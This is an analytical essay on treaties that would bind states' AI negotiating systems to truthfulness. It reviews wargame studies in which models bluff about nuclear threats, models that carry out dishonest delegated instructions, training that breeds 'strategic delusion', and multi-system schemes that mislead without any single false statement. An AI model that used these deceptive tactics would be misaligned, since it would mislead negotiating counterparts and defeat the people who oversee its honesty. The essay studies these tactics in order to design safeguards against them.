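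Payne's most dramatic example of deception is also unclear, because the final announcement was true and the harm came from earlier bluffs. In one game GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it announced a nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, and the simulation's random accident rule turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it said. Gemini could not have acted on the turn 19 announcement, because each side saw the other's announcement only after both had moved. A lie in this simulation could therefore work only by changing what the other side expected on later turns.

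Every game had a winner. In 86% of them one side gained enough territory for a knockout, and the final balance decided the rest. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Three games reached strategic nuclear war, but a model chose it deliberately in only one. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

This was largely due to the rules. The side that escalated further gained territory, one side's gain was the other's loss, and neither could propose a division. Fighting wore down both armies, but those losses did not count in the final result. The rules therefore left no bargaining range of the kind Fearon describes, so there was no peaceful deal that truthful communication could have helped the two sides reach.

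The prompts also pushed the models in the same direction. In one scenario, both models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. The profile of one of the two leaders described him as cunning and unpredictable. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever state it led. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how much they would deceive under neutral prompts.

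GPT-5.2 is the obvious case to examine for the first claim, because it kept its word most often and lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. But it kept its word by announcing restraint and then holding back, and the rules took territory from the side that held back. In games with a deadline, it escalated and won six out of eight, and opponents rated its resolve highly credible 67% of the time, up from 43% in the open-ended games.

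The games each model played against itself come closest to the second claim. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and a knockout by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other but went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne concludes that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict as well as prevent it. With one game per pairing and opposite results, this is only a warning, but it is a sensible one because believing a threat does not make it less threatening. The models also found each other's intentions credible, not disclosures of hidden military facts. Neither side had a hidden shell shortage to disclose, because the simulation showed both of them an estimate of the military balance every turn.

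All these models are now old. The newest contest, in Patel (2026), *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, dates from November 2026 and uses Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which a secret evil team tries to stop the other players from finding its leader. Patel reports that AI models can now conspire, improvise bluffs, and reason together to expose conspiracies and bluffs. This is evidence that current systems could deceive a rival state if told to. The contest can't show whether being truthful puts a player at a disadvantage, because the evil team's role requires lying. Nobody seems to have rerun the Diplomacy contest or Payne's simulation with late-2026 models and published the results.

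### People bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments with people can match the theory much more closely. An experimenter can change one condition and hold the rest fixed, whereas no two wars differ in only one respect, as Abbink points out in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*. The stakes are a few dollars instead of lives, which limits what we can infer from the results about governments. But Fearon's argument depends on the relative sizes of the payoffs, which a laboratory can reproduce.

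In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) tested the two causes of war separately. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

Quek's experiment is the closest thing to a test of the second claim with human subjects. Two truthful states that answered every question and believed every answer would be playing a game without private information. Quek's result therefore suggests that truthfulness would not do much to prevent war between a rising and a declining power, which fits the earlier calculation that such a war can happen with both sides fully informed. It is weaker evidence about a dispute like the one in the payoff table, where power is stable, because a commitment problem that already causes many fights leaves little room for private information to cause more. Private information may also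 have had a real effect that was too small to reach statistical significance.

Other experiments suggest the same limit. Tingley found that bargaining broke down more often when people expected to deal with each other for longer, because a shift in bargaining strength then matters more. This is a problem for a truthfulness agreement, which needs a long relationship so that each side has something to lose by lying. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that, when power was shifting, high fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars as long as the rising power's first offer was large enough. High enough war costs had the same effect in the valley example.

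Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested whether people tell each other more when they cannot lie, which the evidence above does not. They varied whether senders' messages were verifiable and how far senders could commit in advance to a rule for what they would say. The theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects when messages are verifiable and when they are not.

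Suppose, for example, that a responder has a 1/3 chance of being strong, and that the demander offers good terms only if it thinks this chance is at least 1/2.

- If the responder can lie and has made no commitment, the demander ignores what it says and never offers good terms.
- If it can lie but has committed to a rule, it can promise to say "strong" whenever it is strong and half the time when it is weak. "Strong" is then true half the time, and the responder gets good terms in 2/3 of cases. The demander has learned something, because it now knows that a responder that says "weak" is weak.
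- If it cannot lie and has made no commitment, a strong responder proves its strength. The demander takes silence as weakness and learns everything, and the responder gets good terms in 1/3 of cases.
- If it cannot lie but has committed to a rule, it can promise to stay silent whenever it is strong and half the time when it is weak, and to admit weakness otherwise. It is back to good terms in 2/3 of cases, and the demander knows less than it would have without the commitment.

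In theory, a ban on lying should make no difference in this example when senders can fully commit. In the experiment, people responded to commitment in the predicted directions, but some senders revealed more than predicted when messages were verifiable and less when they were not. The ban on lying therefore helped more than the theory predicts.

That is the most encouraging laboratory result for a truthfulness agreement, but a state can program its negotiating system with the kind of silence rule used in the last case. People in the laboratory did not fully exploit that opportunity, but a ministry with analysts and time might. The senders and receivers also had no option of going to war, so the experiment shows how much information gets across but not how many conflicts that information prevents.

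### Handing the lying to a machine

The payoff table treats each state as one decision-maker, but officials will instruct a system that speaks for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies of how people behave when they delegate to a machine, with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants earned more money by reporting higher rolls of a die. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine that reported for them, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set the machine a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

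Participants also gave written instructions to language models and to human agents. They did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions, a difference the Max Planck Institute for Human Development also stresses in its summary. Explicitly prohibiting the specific form of cheating reduced this compliance but usually did not end it.

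The participants in these experiments were individuals taking small sums from an experimenter, with no rival to deceive and no superiors to answer to. A foreign ministry has lawyers and keeps records, and its officials may think that misleading an adversary is part of the job. The pattern still matters for a treaty, because an official who would never order a system to invent stocks of shells may tell it to get the best border it can. This is another reason to judge the system's statements rather than the orders behind them. Delegation also removes the safeguard of human diplomats, some of whom would refuse a dishonest instruction.

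### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies compares negotiations where one AI system is truthful with negotiations where both are, and no other published experiment appears to. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Two AI systems would play the valley dispute with the payoffs from the earlier example, each as the demander half the time and the responder the other half. The responder would privately learn its war cost, the two systems would talk, and the demander would then make its offer. Neither system would be bound to tell the truth in the first condition, only one would be in the second, and both would be in the third. Software would check every statement about war costs against the true figure and block false ones from bound systems. Both systems would know who was bound.

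Each system's score should be its own average payoff, including losses from war, with no bonus for outscoring the others. The instructions should describe the payoffs without mentioning honour, cunning or the fate of the nation. The experiments should use several models and several wordings of the instructions, because even a thousand games between copies of one model might only show how that model tends to play.

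The payoff table gives the predicted scores. The share of disputes that end in war should be 25% when neither system is bound, 12.5% when only one is, and zero when both are. Real systems will make mistakes, but an experiment with about 100 independent disputes in each condition would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the war rate from 25% to 10%. If a system that was bound alone did no worse than when neither was bound, there would be much less reason to make the commitment conditional. If two truthful systems still fought, the experimenters could check whether demanders had disbelieved the answers or had believed them and asked for too much.

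A second round should make military strength the secret, since truthfulness should help most there. In a third, participants should be told there is some chance, say 90%, that the other system is really bound, instead of having the software guarantee it, since no government will ever be certain of that. Another condition should offer arbitration at the known odds instead of truthful systems, to test whether this simpler remedy works as well. Researchers should then repeat the series with people instructing the systems, because the results on delegation suggest that people would ask for more deceit than they would practise themselves.

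## Writing the standard of truth

In the experiment just proposed, software can block every false statement because the experimenters chose the true figure. Two governments have no such known answer to check against, so their agreement has to define what counts as a false statement and name someone to identify them. It could adopt a truthfulness rule, an honesty rule, or a rule that forbids only negligent falsehoods.

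Evans and colleagues gave the first full account of such a standard in 2021 and chose the negligence rule as the workable form of truthfulness. Evans later called for research testing whether systems stay truthful when another goal, such as brokering a deal, conflicts with truthfulness, and whether they tell "obedient" falsehoods on request. None of this work, including Forethought's honesty policy for AI companies, deals with governments, and some of the 2021 arguments are weaker when the speaker is a state with secrets.

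### Why an honesty rule is not enough

An honesty rule can reward false beliefs. Suppose a ministry trains its negotiating system by rewarding it for winning concessions and penalising it for saying anything it does not believe. The army has enough shells for four months. If the system believes this and says so, it wins little. If it believes this but says "two years", it is penalised. If it comes to believe "two years", it can say so without penalty and win a great deal, so training pushes it towards the false belief. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. The delusion need not harm the state, because a developer might switch the belief on only for talks with the rival, while the army's own planning system kept using the four-month figure.

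A developer who wanted to lie could also build a system too opaque for anyone to read its beliefs, or a network of systems in which no part asserts anything it disbelieves. Under a truthfulness rule, the owner is responsible for the whole network.

The main advantage of a truthfulness rule is that a judge can check statements against the world, but this advantage is smaller between rival states. Anyone can test a company's claim that its hats block ultraviolet light, an example from Evans and colleagues, but nobody outside the responder's army can count the shells in its depots. Judging truthfulness would require access to the depots, while judging honesty would require access to the AI system, which some governments might find easier to grant. On balance, truthfulness still looks like the better basis, because facts about depots tend to come out eventually, while a belief the system held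 for only one meeting may leave no trace. Evans and colleagues would keep honesty checks as a supplement when certifying a system.

### How the negligence test works

Suppose the responder's system says, "We have 60,000 troops on the border." There are 40,000 regular soldiers there, and another 20,000 reservists live nearby.

The judge starts with what the statement means. Evans and colleagues propose weighting each possible meaning by how likely a listener is to have understood it that way. Say there is an 80% chance that the demander took "troops" to mean regulars and a 20% chance that it included reservists. The judge then scores the accuracy of each reading from 0 to 1, using everything known by the time of the ruling, including facts that came out later. If the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, the statement's overall accuracy is

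$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26.$$

If the agreement sets the threshold at 0.5, the statement was unacceptably likely to be false. To decide whether it was also negligent, the judge has a group of benchmark AI systems score it using only the information available when the responder's system made it. If their score is also below 0.5, the statement was negligent. If they score it 0.7 because the error came to light only afterwards, the statement was a blameless mistake.

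Evans and colleagues also consider a simpler test, which compares a system's statement with what other AI systems would have said in the same position. They warn that this test fails when every system in a field has an incentive to make the same false claim. Diplomacy is such a field because any ministry's system might inflate its country's troop numbers. The test would therefore work better there if the benchmark systems had no stake in the dispute.

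The "information available" includes whatever the system could easily have looked up and whatever its owner should have given it. A ministry therefore cannot escape blame by keeping the true count out of its negotiating system. If the system was deceived by an outsider it had good reason to trust, nobody is to blame.

Penalties should rise steeply with the size of the falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest, as one option, scoring each statement as $(1 - \text{accuracy})^a$, where a larger $a$ puts more weight on the worst cases. With $a = 1$, ten slightly loose statements, each with an accuracy of 0.8, total 2, twice the score of one complete lie. With $a = 3$, they total only 0.08, while the lie still scores 1. The steeper scale suits rival states because they have more to fear from one large lie about shells than from a hundred rounded figures.

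### Six statements graded

The table applies the three rules to things the responder's system might say about the valley. It leaves aside any exemption for military deception.

| Statement | Truthfulness rule | Honesty rule | Negligence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False troop count:** "We have 60,000 regulars here," when the ministry knows there are 40,000 | Breach | Breach only if the system knows the real number | Breach |
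| **Sincere error:** "We have 40,000 regulars here," when a brigade left overnight and has not yet reported | Breach | No breach | No breach, unless the system should have checked |
| **Misleading selection:** "Two brigades arrived this month," when three others left | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| **Threat:** "We will fight if you cross this line" | Unclear until someone crosses it | Breach if the system expects its government to back down | Breach if the government's plans already made fighting unlikely |
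| **Probability:** "We have a 70% chance of winning" | One war cannot prove it false | Breach if the system's own estimate is different | Breach if the evidence clearly pointed elsewhere |
| **Refusal:** "We do not discuss our stocks" | No breach | No breach | No breach |

The rules differ most on the first two statements. An honesty rule permits the false troop count if the ministry has deceived its own system, while a strict truthfulness rule punishes an error that nobody could have avoided. The negligence rule handles both cases sensibly, but it requires a judge to work out what the system could have known.

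All three rules permit a refusal, although a refusal can reveal something. The refusal "We do not discuss our stocks" makes no claim about the stocks, but "I don't know" is a claim about the system itself, and it is false if the figures are in the system's files. Evans and colleagues point out that without reliable tools for looking inside a system, a judge has only indirect evidence about such statements. Between governments, a log of which files the system had opened might often be enough evidence.

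### Threats, promises and forecasts

A threat is hard to judge true or false because its truth depends on a decision nobody has made yet. The system may report the cabinet's intention accurately, and the cabinet may then change its mind or lose power. If the threat deters the rival, no one finds out whether it was true.

Evans and colleagues briefly discuss, in a footnote, AI systems that make promises about their own behaviour. They would probably treat a broken promise as negligent unless something unexpected had made it much harder to keep. This is a reasonable rule for a promise to withdraw troops, because the other side has relied on it and loses if it is broken. But the rule could do real damage if it also covered threats, because a government that threatened war and then decided against it would be in breach for choosing peace. The rule would make threats more credible by making it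 harder to back down, but it would also push a government towards fighting whenever a rival defied its threat.

It would be better to judge a threat only by the facts on the day the system makes it. "The cabinet has ordered the army to fire if you cross this line" is true or false today, and a later change of orders does not make it a lie. The system could report such orders or decline to discuss them, but it could not invent them. A government that had not decided whether to fire would have to let its system say so or say nothing.

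Forecasts need their own treatment, because a state that claims a 70% chance of victory and then loses may still have been right about the odds. Under the negligence rule, the judge compares the claim with the judge's own estimate, made with all the evidence, and with the benchmark systems' estimate. Suppose the judge's estimate is 50% and the benchmark's is 60%. Evans and colleagues would excuse any figure between the two, since it is closer to the judge's estimate than the benchmark is. A claim of 90% would probably be a breach, and whether a claim of 70% was one would depend on the threshold.

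They also distinguish a probability from the confidence behind it. "Exactly 70%, having considered everything" implies that further inquiry is pointless, whereas "perhaps 70%, but we know little about your air defences" invites it. They would judge the tentative version less strictly. Critics of truthfulness standards answer that professed uncertainty can also deceive. If a system with access to every depot says it is unsure how long the shells will last, the demander will infer that the stocks are hard to count, which may be untrue. An agreement should therefore treat a claim of uncertainty as a statement that can be false.

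### Honest mistakes

Evans remarks that even the best human experts sometimes say false things, and a negotiating system will say far more than any expert. If each side's system answers 200 factual questions a day, 250 days a year, and gets one in a thousand wrong, it will make 50 false statements a year without any intent to deceive. Under a strict truthfulness rule, each state would be in breach about once a week, and both would soon stop taking breaches seriously. A government could then hide a deliberate lie among the 50 honest errors.

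The negligence rule excuses most of these errors but does not repair the damage. The demander may already have drawn a border on the basis of a sincere but wrong troop count. Honest mistakes therefore need their own rule, and the obvious one is a duty to correct them. Since no system can avoid every blameless error, Evans suggests that AI systems in general could be required to correct quickly any error that someone points out. Between states, the duty should also apply to errors that only the speaker has noticed, because the listener often cannot see them. If a settlement has already been based on the false figure, the other side could have the right to reopen the terms that depended on it.

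A judge could also check a year of corrections for errors that tend to favor the speaker. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie partly as a statement that, in slightly different circumstances, would have changed with what benefited the speaker and hardly at all with the facts. If mistakes were equally likely to flatter or hurt the speaker, the chance that at least 35 of 50 would be flattering is about 0.3%. Such a result would justify an investigation but would not prove deceit, because staff may simply check bad news more carefully than good news. The method would also miss a single well-timed lie.

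### Misleading without saying anything false

The statement about the two brigades passes all three tests, and critics see this as the central weakness of truthfulness standards. A system that gains by misleading people but can no longer state falsehoods will mislead them in other ways. It may select facts, tell a suggestive story or rely on a mistake it expects the listener to make. Several AI systems can also divide a false conclusion among themselves, each supplying a piece that is true or nearly true, so that none is responsible for the whole. Because the standard also makes listeners more trusting, the result could be worse than having no rule.

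Evans and colleagues reply with truthfulness amplification, which means asking a truthful system follow-up questions until it can no longer mislead. The demander could ask "Do you have more troops here than a month ago?" or "Would I change my mind if I saw all your figures?" It could also ask whether an independent auditor would call the last three minutes of conversation misleading. If the auditor has a public record of past rulings, that question has a true answer, and a system that answers it wrongly has told a negligent falsehood.

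Critics doubt that ordinary users will ask such questions, and they expect a system that knows its users well to mislead only those who won't. This objection is much weaker between states, because a foreign ministry has analysts, its own AI systems and good reason to be suspicious. But amplification has another weakness in this setting. Evans and colleagues assume that refusing to answer looks suspicious enough that most systems will answer. Military negotiators routinely refuse questions, usually for good reasons, so the responder's system can mention the two new brigades and then decline to discuss totals without arousing much suspicion.

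An agreement could close part of this gap by requiring a state whose system volunteers a fact to answer a short list of agreed follow-up questions on the same subject. If the fact were about troop movements, one question might be whether the total went up or down. The state could still avoid these questions by not raising the subject. The agreement should also treat all of a state's covered systems as one speaker, so that the state gains nothing by splitting a misleading message among them. Neither measure deals with stories, flattery or emotional pressure. For those the demander has to rely on its own judgement, and its government should tell its negotiators plainly that a truthful system can still do harm.

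Critics also object to penalties that depend only on how false a statement is, because a trivial slip would be punished as heavily as an equally false lie that wins half the valley. They would rather measure the harm. Evans and colleagues had considered a rule against damaging falsehoods and rejected it because proving damage means tracing the effects of a statement long after someone made it, and a victim may never learn of the deception. In the valley, the demander would have to show what border it would have obtained if it had known the truth. As a simpler compromise, the two states could list in advance the subjects where a lie would matter most, such as ammunition, troop numbers and mobilisation orders, and set higher penalties for those.

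### Who could judge

Evans and colleagues propose certification bodies, which would test AI systems before anyone used them, and adjudication bodies, which would rule on particular statements when someone challenged them.

Certifying a system that rarely errs takes a lot of testing. If it tells one negligent falsehood in every thousand answers, testers need several thousand questions just to estimate the rate, so they would have to automate much of the work. The questions also have to resemble those the system will face in use, which is hard to ensure when its most important conversation may take place in a crisis unlike any before it. Evans and colleagues suggest that testers could also check that the system never lies to cover up an earlier mistake, a property that might hold even in the worst case. Another AI system would question it closely about each false answer to see whether it changes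 its answer.

Adjudication deals with real conversations and can work in tiers. Cheap software checks any statement that looks doubtful, and a full inquiry follows only when the software is unsure or one side is willing to pay for it. If full inquiries are rare, the parties can afford expert panels and detailed reports for them. Trust in the software's checks depends on how well they predict what full inquiries would find.

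This design assumes that the judge can find out the facts. Evans and colleagues worry that AI systems may one day understand some subjects better than the people judging them. The judge must then either penalise claims it cannot check, which loses useful information, or accept them, which lets the system lie freely. Judges of claims about classified forces already face this problem, because the speaker's state knows how many shells it has and the judge does not.

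Each possible judge has a drawback. A commission of experts from both countries would see what each government most wants to hide from the other. A neutral country or an international body might be less threatening, but it would have to keep both rivals' secrets, so it could not publish the detailed reasons that Evans and colleagues recommend. Trusted AI systems could examine the records inside the speaker's own facilities and report only whether a statement was true, provided that both sides trusted those systems and the records. The least intrusive option is for each state to store its figures under seal and for a judge to open them years later, which would expose a lie but too late to prevent the harm it caused.

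Even a judge with full access might not be impartial. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture a truth-judging body and use it for censorship or propaganda. To limit this danger, they propose that the body rule only on egregious falsehoods, allow a system to state an unpopular view if it says that most people disagree, and treat many rulings as provisional. They also suggest spreading the work across many people, as Wikipedia and prediction markets do. Critics think this treats capture as an accident when it should be expected, because control over what AI systems may say confers a great deal of power and powerful groups will compete for it. They add that decentralised judges have their best record on questions whose answers soon become clear, and a much weaker one where people strongly want a particular answer.

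Two rival states have some protection that a single society lacks, because each can veto a judge the other controls. But they may then agree on no judge, or only on one too timid to rule against anybody. It would help to limit the judge to questions with definite answers, such as how many guns are in a disputed valley, which a war or a satellite may eventually reveal. Both governments have strong reasons to get the valley's historical ownership wrong, and each would want to control a body that ruled on it. The agreement could leave such claims outside the rule, although the systems could then go on repeating national myths.

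### The 1936 broadcasting convention

*Transnational Communication and Defamatory Speech* (Goldberg, 2006) describes a 1931 agreement between Germany and Poland as a forerunner of the 1936 broadcasting convention. The agreement seems to have followed a broadcast from a German circus in which clowns told anti-Polish jokes. In 1936 the dispute was about hostile propaganda, and governments met in Geneva from 17 to 23 September to conclude a treaty (League of Nations, *Final Act*, 1936).

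The test in Article 3 of the League of Nations text, whether a statement's incorrectness "is or ought to be known", removes the excuse of ignorance, but only for the persons responsible for the broadcast. If a ministry gave a radio station a false report that the station had no means of checking, the ministry could argue that those persons had done nothing wrong. The article also requires a judge to predict whether a falsehood was likely to do harm. A clause for AI systems could avoid both problems:

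> No covered system shall state as fact to the other party anything that its own government, or a competent AI system with access to that government's records, should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Each party shall correct a false statement within 48 hours of learning that it is false, even if nobody was negligent.

Twenty-eight states signed the convention, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, but Germany, Japan and the United States did not. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936) reported that the Italian delegation had taken a prominent part in the discussions but left the day before the signing, and that Hungary also withheld its signature. Goldberg quotes the historian Philip Taylor's view that the convention was "virtually meaningless" without Germany and Italy, whose radio propaganda was causing the most concern. The treaty record that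 the United Nations took over from the League of Nations shows that 13 of the 28 signatories never ratified the convention.

Britain joined despite concerns about how the convention would affect the BBC. In a memorandum that Goldberg cites, the Foreign Office worried that the duty to verify news would raise "a very big question with the BBC", since the government did not want to appear to censor it. The Foreign Office minister Viscount Cranborne reassured Parliament that the articles on accuracy did not restrict propaganda and merely "prohibit falsehoods on questions of fact" (Hansard, 1937). He added that most of the convention bound its members only towards each other, but that these articles might also apply to broadcasts aimed at non-members. Britain would then have had to be truthful in its broadcasts to Germany, which was not a member and had no such duty in return. Within a few years,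 Goldberg notes, Britain was planning German-language broadcasts into Germany through Radio Luxembourg, and some have accused it of breaching the convention.

Article 7 of the treaty required states that could not settle a dispute through diplomacy or their existing arrangements to take it to arbitration or a court. The default was the Permanent Court of International Justice for members that accepted its statute. Several signatories evidently thought this would be too slow. Belgium maintained that it could still jam improper broadcasts, Spain reserved the right to stop harmful propaganda by any means if the procedure did not work at once, and the Soviet Union claimed a right to retaliate while a case was pending. A negotiating system would raise the same problem, because a false answer can produce a bad settlement in an afternoon. An AI agreement would need to provide for a provisional ruling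 within hours, or a right to suspend the talks until there was one.

During the Cold War, the League of Nations convention gained a group of communist members that rejected compulsory judgment. When Bulgaria joined in the early 1970s, it said it would treat any court ruling made without its consent as void. East Germany, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and others made similar reservations in the 1980s. Britain objected to several of them, then left the convention in 1985. That August the United States, which had never joined, welcomed the Western withdrawals. It called the convention "singularly ineffective" and complained that communist states had refused arbitration while claiming a right to jam broadcasts. Mongolia and Czechoslovakia dropped their reservations in 1990 and 1991, after the main Western powers had left.

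Hardly anyone tried to enforce this ban on false statements, so its record doesn't show that such a ban cannot work. The most aggressive broadcasters never joined, and many later members refused to let anyone judge them without their consent. Two rivals negotiating directly would avoid the first problem, since there is no agreement unless both sign, but they would still face the second. The convention remains in force, and Liberia joined it in 2005. Goldberg found in 2006 that its members had rarely, if ever, invoked it.

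## Deciding which systems and uses are covered

The broadcasting convention covered radio stations but did not prohibit diplomats from lying to each other. An AI agreement also has to specify what it covers, because a state may run many systems whose statements reach its rival. In the valley dispute, the responder's negotiating system discusses the border, an army hotline answers questions about stray drones, and an intelligence service runs false accounts on the demander's social networks. The agreement could cover only the negotiating system, or the hotline as well, or all three.

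### From one system to all of them

| Coverage | What it protects | What it leaves open | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One designated negotiating system** | Answers in the talks themselves | False statements by every other official system | Bluffing by machine in those talks |
| **All AI that communicates officially with the other government** | Hotlines, embassies and military liaison as well | Covert operations, propaganda, and AI that only advises people | Bluffing by machine in any official exchange |
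| **Every state AI system** | The other side's public and armed forces too | Lies that people tell | AI-run decoys, undercover work and influence operations |

A single designated system is the easiest to name in a treaty and to inspect, but this leaves a state's other systems free to lie. The designated system might refuse to discuss artillery shells, as the agreement allows, while an uncovered system on the army's hotline claims that stocks will last two years. The other side should ignore that claim, but officials dealing with a dozen systems in a crisis may lose track of which ones are bound. If the crisis begins with a clash between patrols, the two sides may well be talking over the hotline when a lie would do the most harm.

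An agreement that covers all official AI systems addresses both problems, but it has to define what counts as official speech by an AI. A diplomat may read out a note that an AI system drafted. If coverage depends on who wrote the note, a ministry can avoid it by having a clerk reword the text. It is easier to have each government register the channels its systems use to communicate with the other, and to count everything that arrives through them as a covered statement, even if a minister typed it. Evans and colleagues expect high standards of truthfulness to be about as useful between AI systems as between AI and people, so the rule should also apply when both sender and recipient are AI systems and when the message is a spreadsheet of troop numbers.

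The case for covering all systems and uses is that the most damaging lies may never pass through an official channel. Evans and colleagues warn that a conversational system can lie to the people who know least about a subject and tell the truth to those who would notice a lie. An influence operation could use such a system to tell villagers that their army is about to abandon them, while giving journalists accurate answers.

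However, if the agreement covered covert systems, a state could show that it was complying only by listing them, and an AI that works undercover has to lie about its identity. Many governments would probably sign and go on using such systems, which would endanger the part of the agreement they meant to honor. If a state runs 20 covert systems and its rival has a 5% chance of exposing each one in a given year, the chance of at least one exposure that year is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A proven breach in most years would give the rival reason to doubt the state's negotiating system too.

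The middle option therefore looks best, with influence operations left to a separate agreement if states want one. This option needs an exemption for research. Evans and colleagues would let researchers build and study untruthful systems that talk only to their own developers. A defence ministry has a similar need when it wants an AI to play a lying opponent in a war game.

### Lying through people

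All three options leave people free to lie, and Evans and colleagues intend their standards to work that way. The responder can have its system refuse every question about shells and then have its ambassador lie and say "two years". The agreement may seem pointless if lies move from machines to people.

But as Fearon's argument implies, the demander already discounts what the ambassador says, and the agreement gives it no new reason to believe him. If the covered system has to answer the question and the demander bases its offer only on that answer, human lies don't change the payoffs in the table. There may also be fewer lies in total, since people in the delegation experiments were far more honest when they had to do the reporting themselves.

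The main danger is that people will use a system's credibility to make their own lies more convincing. For example, a general might falsely tell the system that the army has enough shells for two years, and the system might then write, "The general staff reports that the army has shells for two years." That sentence is literally true, because the staff did report it. An agreement needs a rule for such cases, and several are possible.

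Under a labelled relay, the system may pass on a human claim if it names the person responsible and states that the claim falls outside the agreement. The demander can then give the claim no more weight than other statements the agreement doesn't cover, such as an ambassador's remarks at dinner. The label must also be true, so a system that has read the depot records cannot add that it has no information on the subject. The weakness is that labels get lost, for example when an aide condenses a long transcript into a page for the president.

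A duty not to vouch goes further by barring the system from endorsing a human's claim or basing its own arguments on it. If the demander asks whether the records support the general's claims, the system must either answer truthfully every time or decline every time. Even if it always declines, the demander will notice which of those claims the system later asserts itself. This helps the demander at the general's expense, but a government with a genuine secret to protect can keep its system from discussing the subject at all.

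A ban on official contradiction would apply to people directly. Once the system had said "four months", no official could tell the other government "two years". This gives the most protection, but it would also punish an official who truthfully corrected the system's mistake, and it could cause trouble for ministers who are really addressing their own voters. The ban would not cover the dinner conversation if the system had said nothing about shells. A milder version would let the system's statement stand unless the government formally corrects it through the covered channel, where the correction must also be true.

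The best combination is probably a labelled relay, a duty not to vouch and this milder rule on contradiction. The demander can then ask the ambassador to have the system confirm what he said. People can still lie under these rules, but a truthful channel is worth having unless a government can refuse every important question and leave those subjects to its ambassador, in which case the channel is worth very little.

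### What the law of war suggests for exemptions

Armed forces have long had to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable deception. The main modern text is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It permits ruses of war, such as "camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation", but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means "inviting the confidence of an adversary" that the law of war protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, while intending to betray that confidence.

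In 1944 the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, with dummy landing craft and false radio traffic, so that Germany would expect the invasion near Calais. This deception was a lawful ruse. But a soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots the enemy who comes to take him prisoner commits perfidy. He exploits trust that the law created, and if soldiers did this often, nobody could safely accept a surrender. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also lists pretending to want to negotiate under a flag of truce as an example of perfidy.

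A covered channel resembles a flag of truce in that the demander believes what it hears there only because of the agreement. This suggests permitting ordinary military deception everywhere except in the channel. The responder could put inflatable tanks on a hillside, but its covered system could not say that they were real. The analogy is limited because Article 37 of Additional Protocol I bans perfidy only in armed conflict and only when it is used to kill, injure or capture, so it would not forbid a peacetime lie about shells that won half a valley. The United States has also never ratified the protocol, although it accepts that perfidy of this kind is unlawful.

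Exempting ruses creates a practical problem for the government that uses them. The officers behind the inflatable tanks will want few people to know about them, and may not tell the foreign ministry. The ministry's system could then repeat a false inventory to the demander without anyone at the ministry knowing it was false. This would be a breach under the negligence test, because the government knew the truth. If the system refused to discuss tanks only once the decoys were in place, the refusal would reveal the ruse. The two states should therefore agree in advance on subjects that neither system discusses, such as the location of individual units, and their military planners should confine ruses to those subjects.

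The agreement should not lapse when fighting starts. Enemies still have to arrange ceasefires, prisoner exchanges and safe routes for civilians, and they have to rely mostly on each other's word to do it.

### Honesty rules that already exist

Several honesty rules already apply to AI systems that a government might use, but none of them includes a promise that a foreign state could rely on.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, came closest in its wording. Under the October 2025 edition, a model by default should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", which would include a foreign government on the other side of a negotiation. But the company, the developer or the user could override this rule with explicit instructions, so a ministry using the model could have turned it off.

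The same edition had a rule about secrets that conflicts with a truthfulness agreement. When instructions were explicitly confidential and even a refusal would have revealed them, the model was supposed to answer as if it did not know the information. OpenAI ranked lying as worse than refusing but better than revealing the secret. A system that followed this rule might deny knowing a figure that its ministry had marked as confidential, which would clearly breach the standard in the previous section.

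*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced OpenAI's current edition, dated 29 October 2026, which now includes honesty and transparency among its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with its predecessor and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. Users can still explicitly override principles set at the user level, which is where the October 2025 edition placed the ban on lying. If the ban is still at that level, the ministry can still override it. Mowshowitz also notes a new instruction that the model should not get around restrictions by delegation or indirect action. A treaty could use a similar rule against lying through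 intermediaries.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is stricter about lying. Under it, Claude should be honest with the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, which is close to what a truthfulness agreement needs. But Anthropic wrote the document for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and says that some of its specialised models "don't fully fit" it. A rival could not assume that the constitution applied to a model built for a defence ministry.

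The American rule for federal purchases comes from Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, whose "truth-seeking" principle requires LLMs to "be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis." A foreign diplomat who typed a question might count as a user, but the order governs what agencies buy and gives outsiders no enforceable rights. It also calls for exceptions, where appropriate, for national security systems, and a system used to negotiate borders could well be one.

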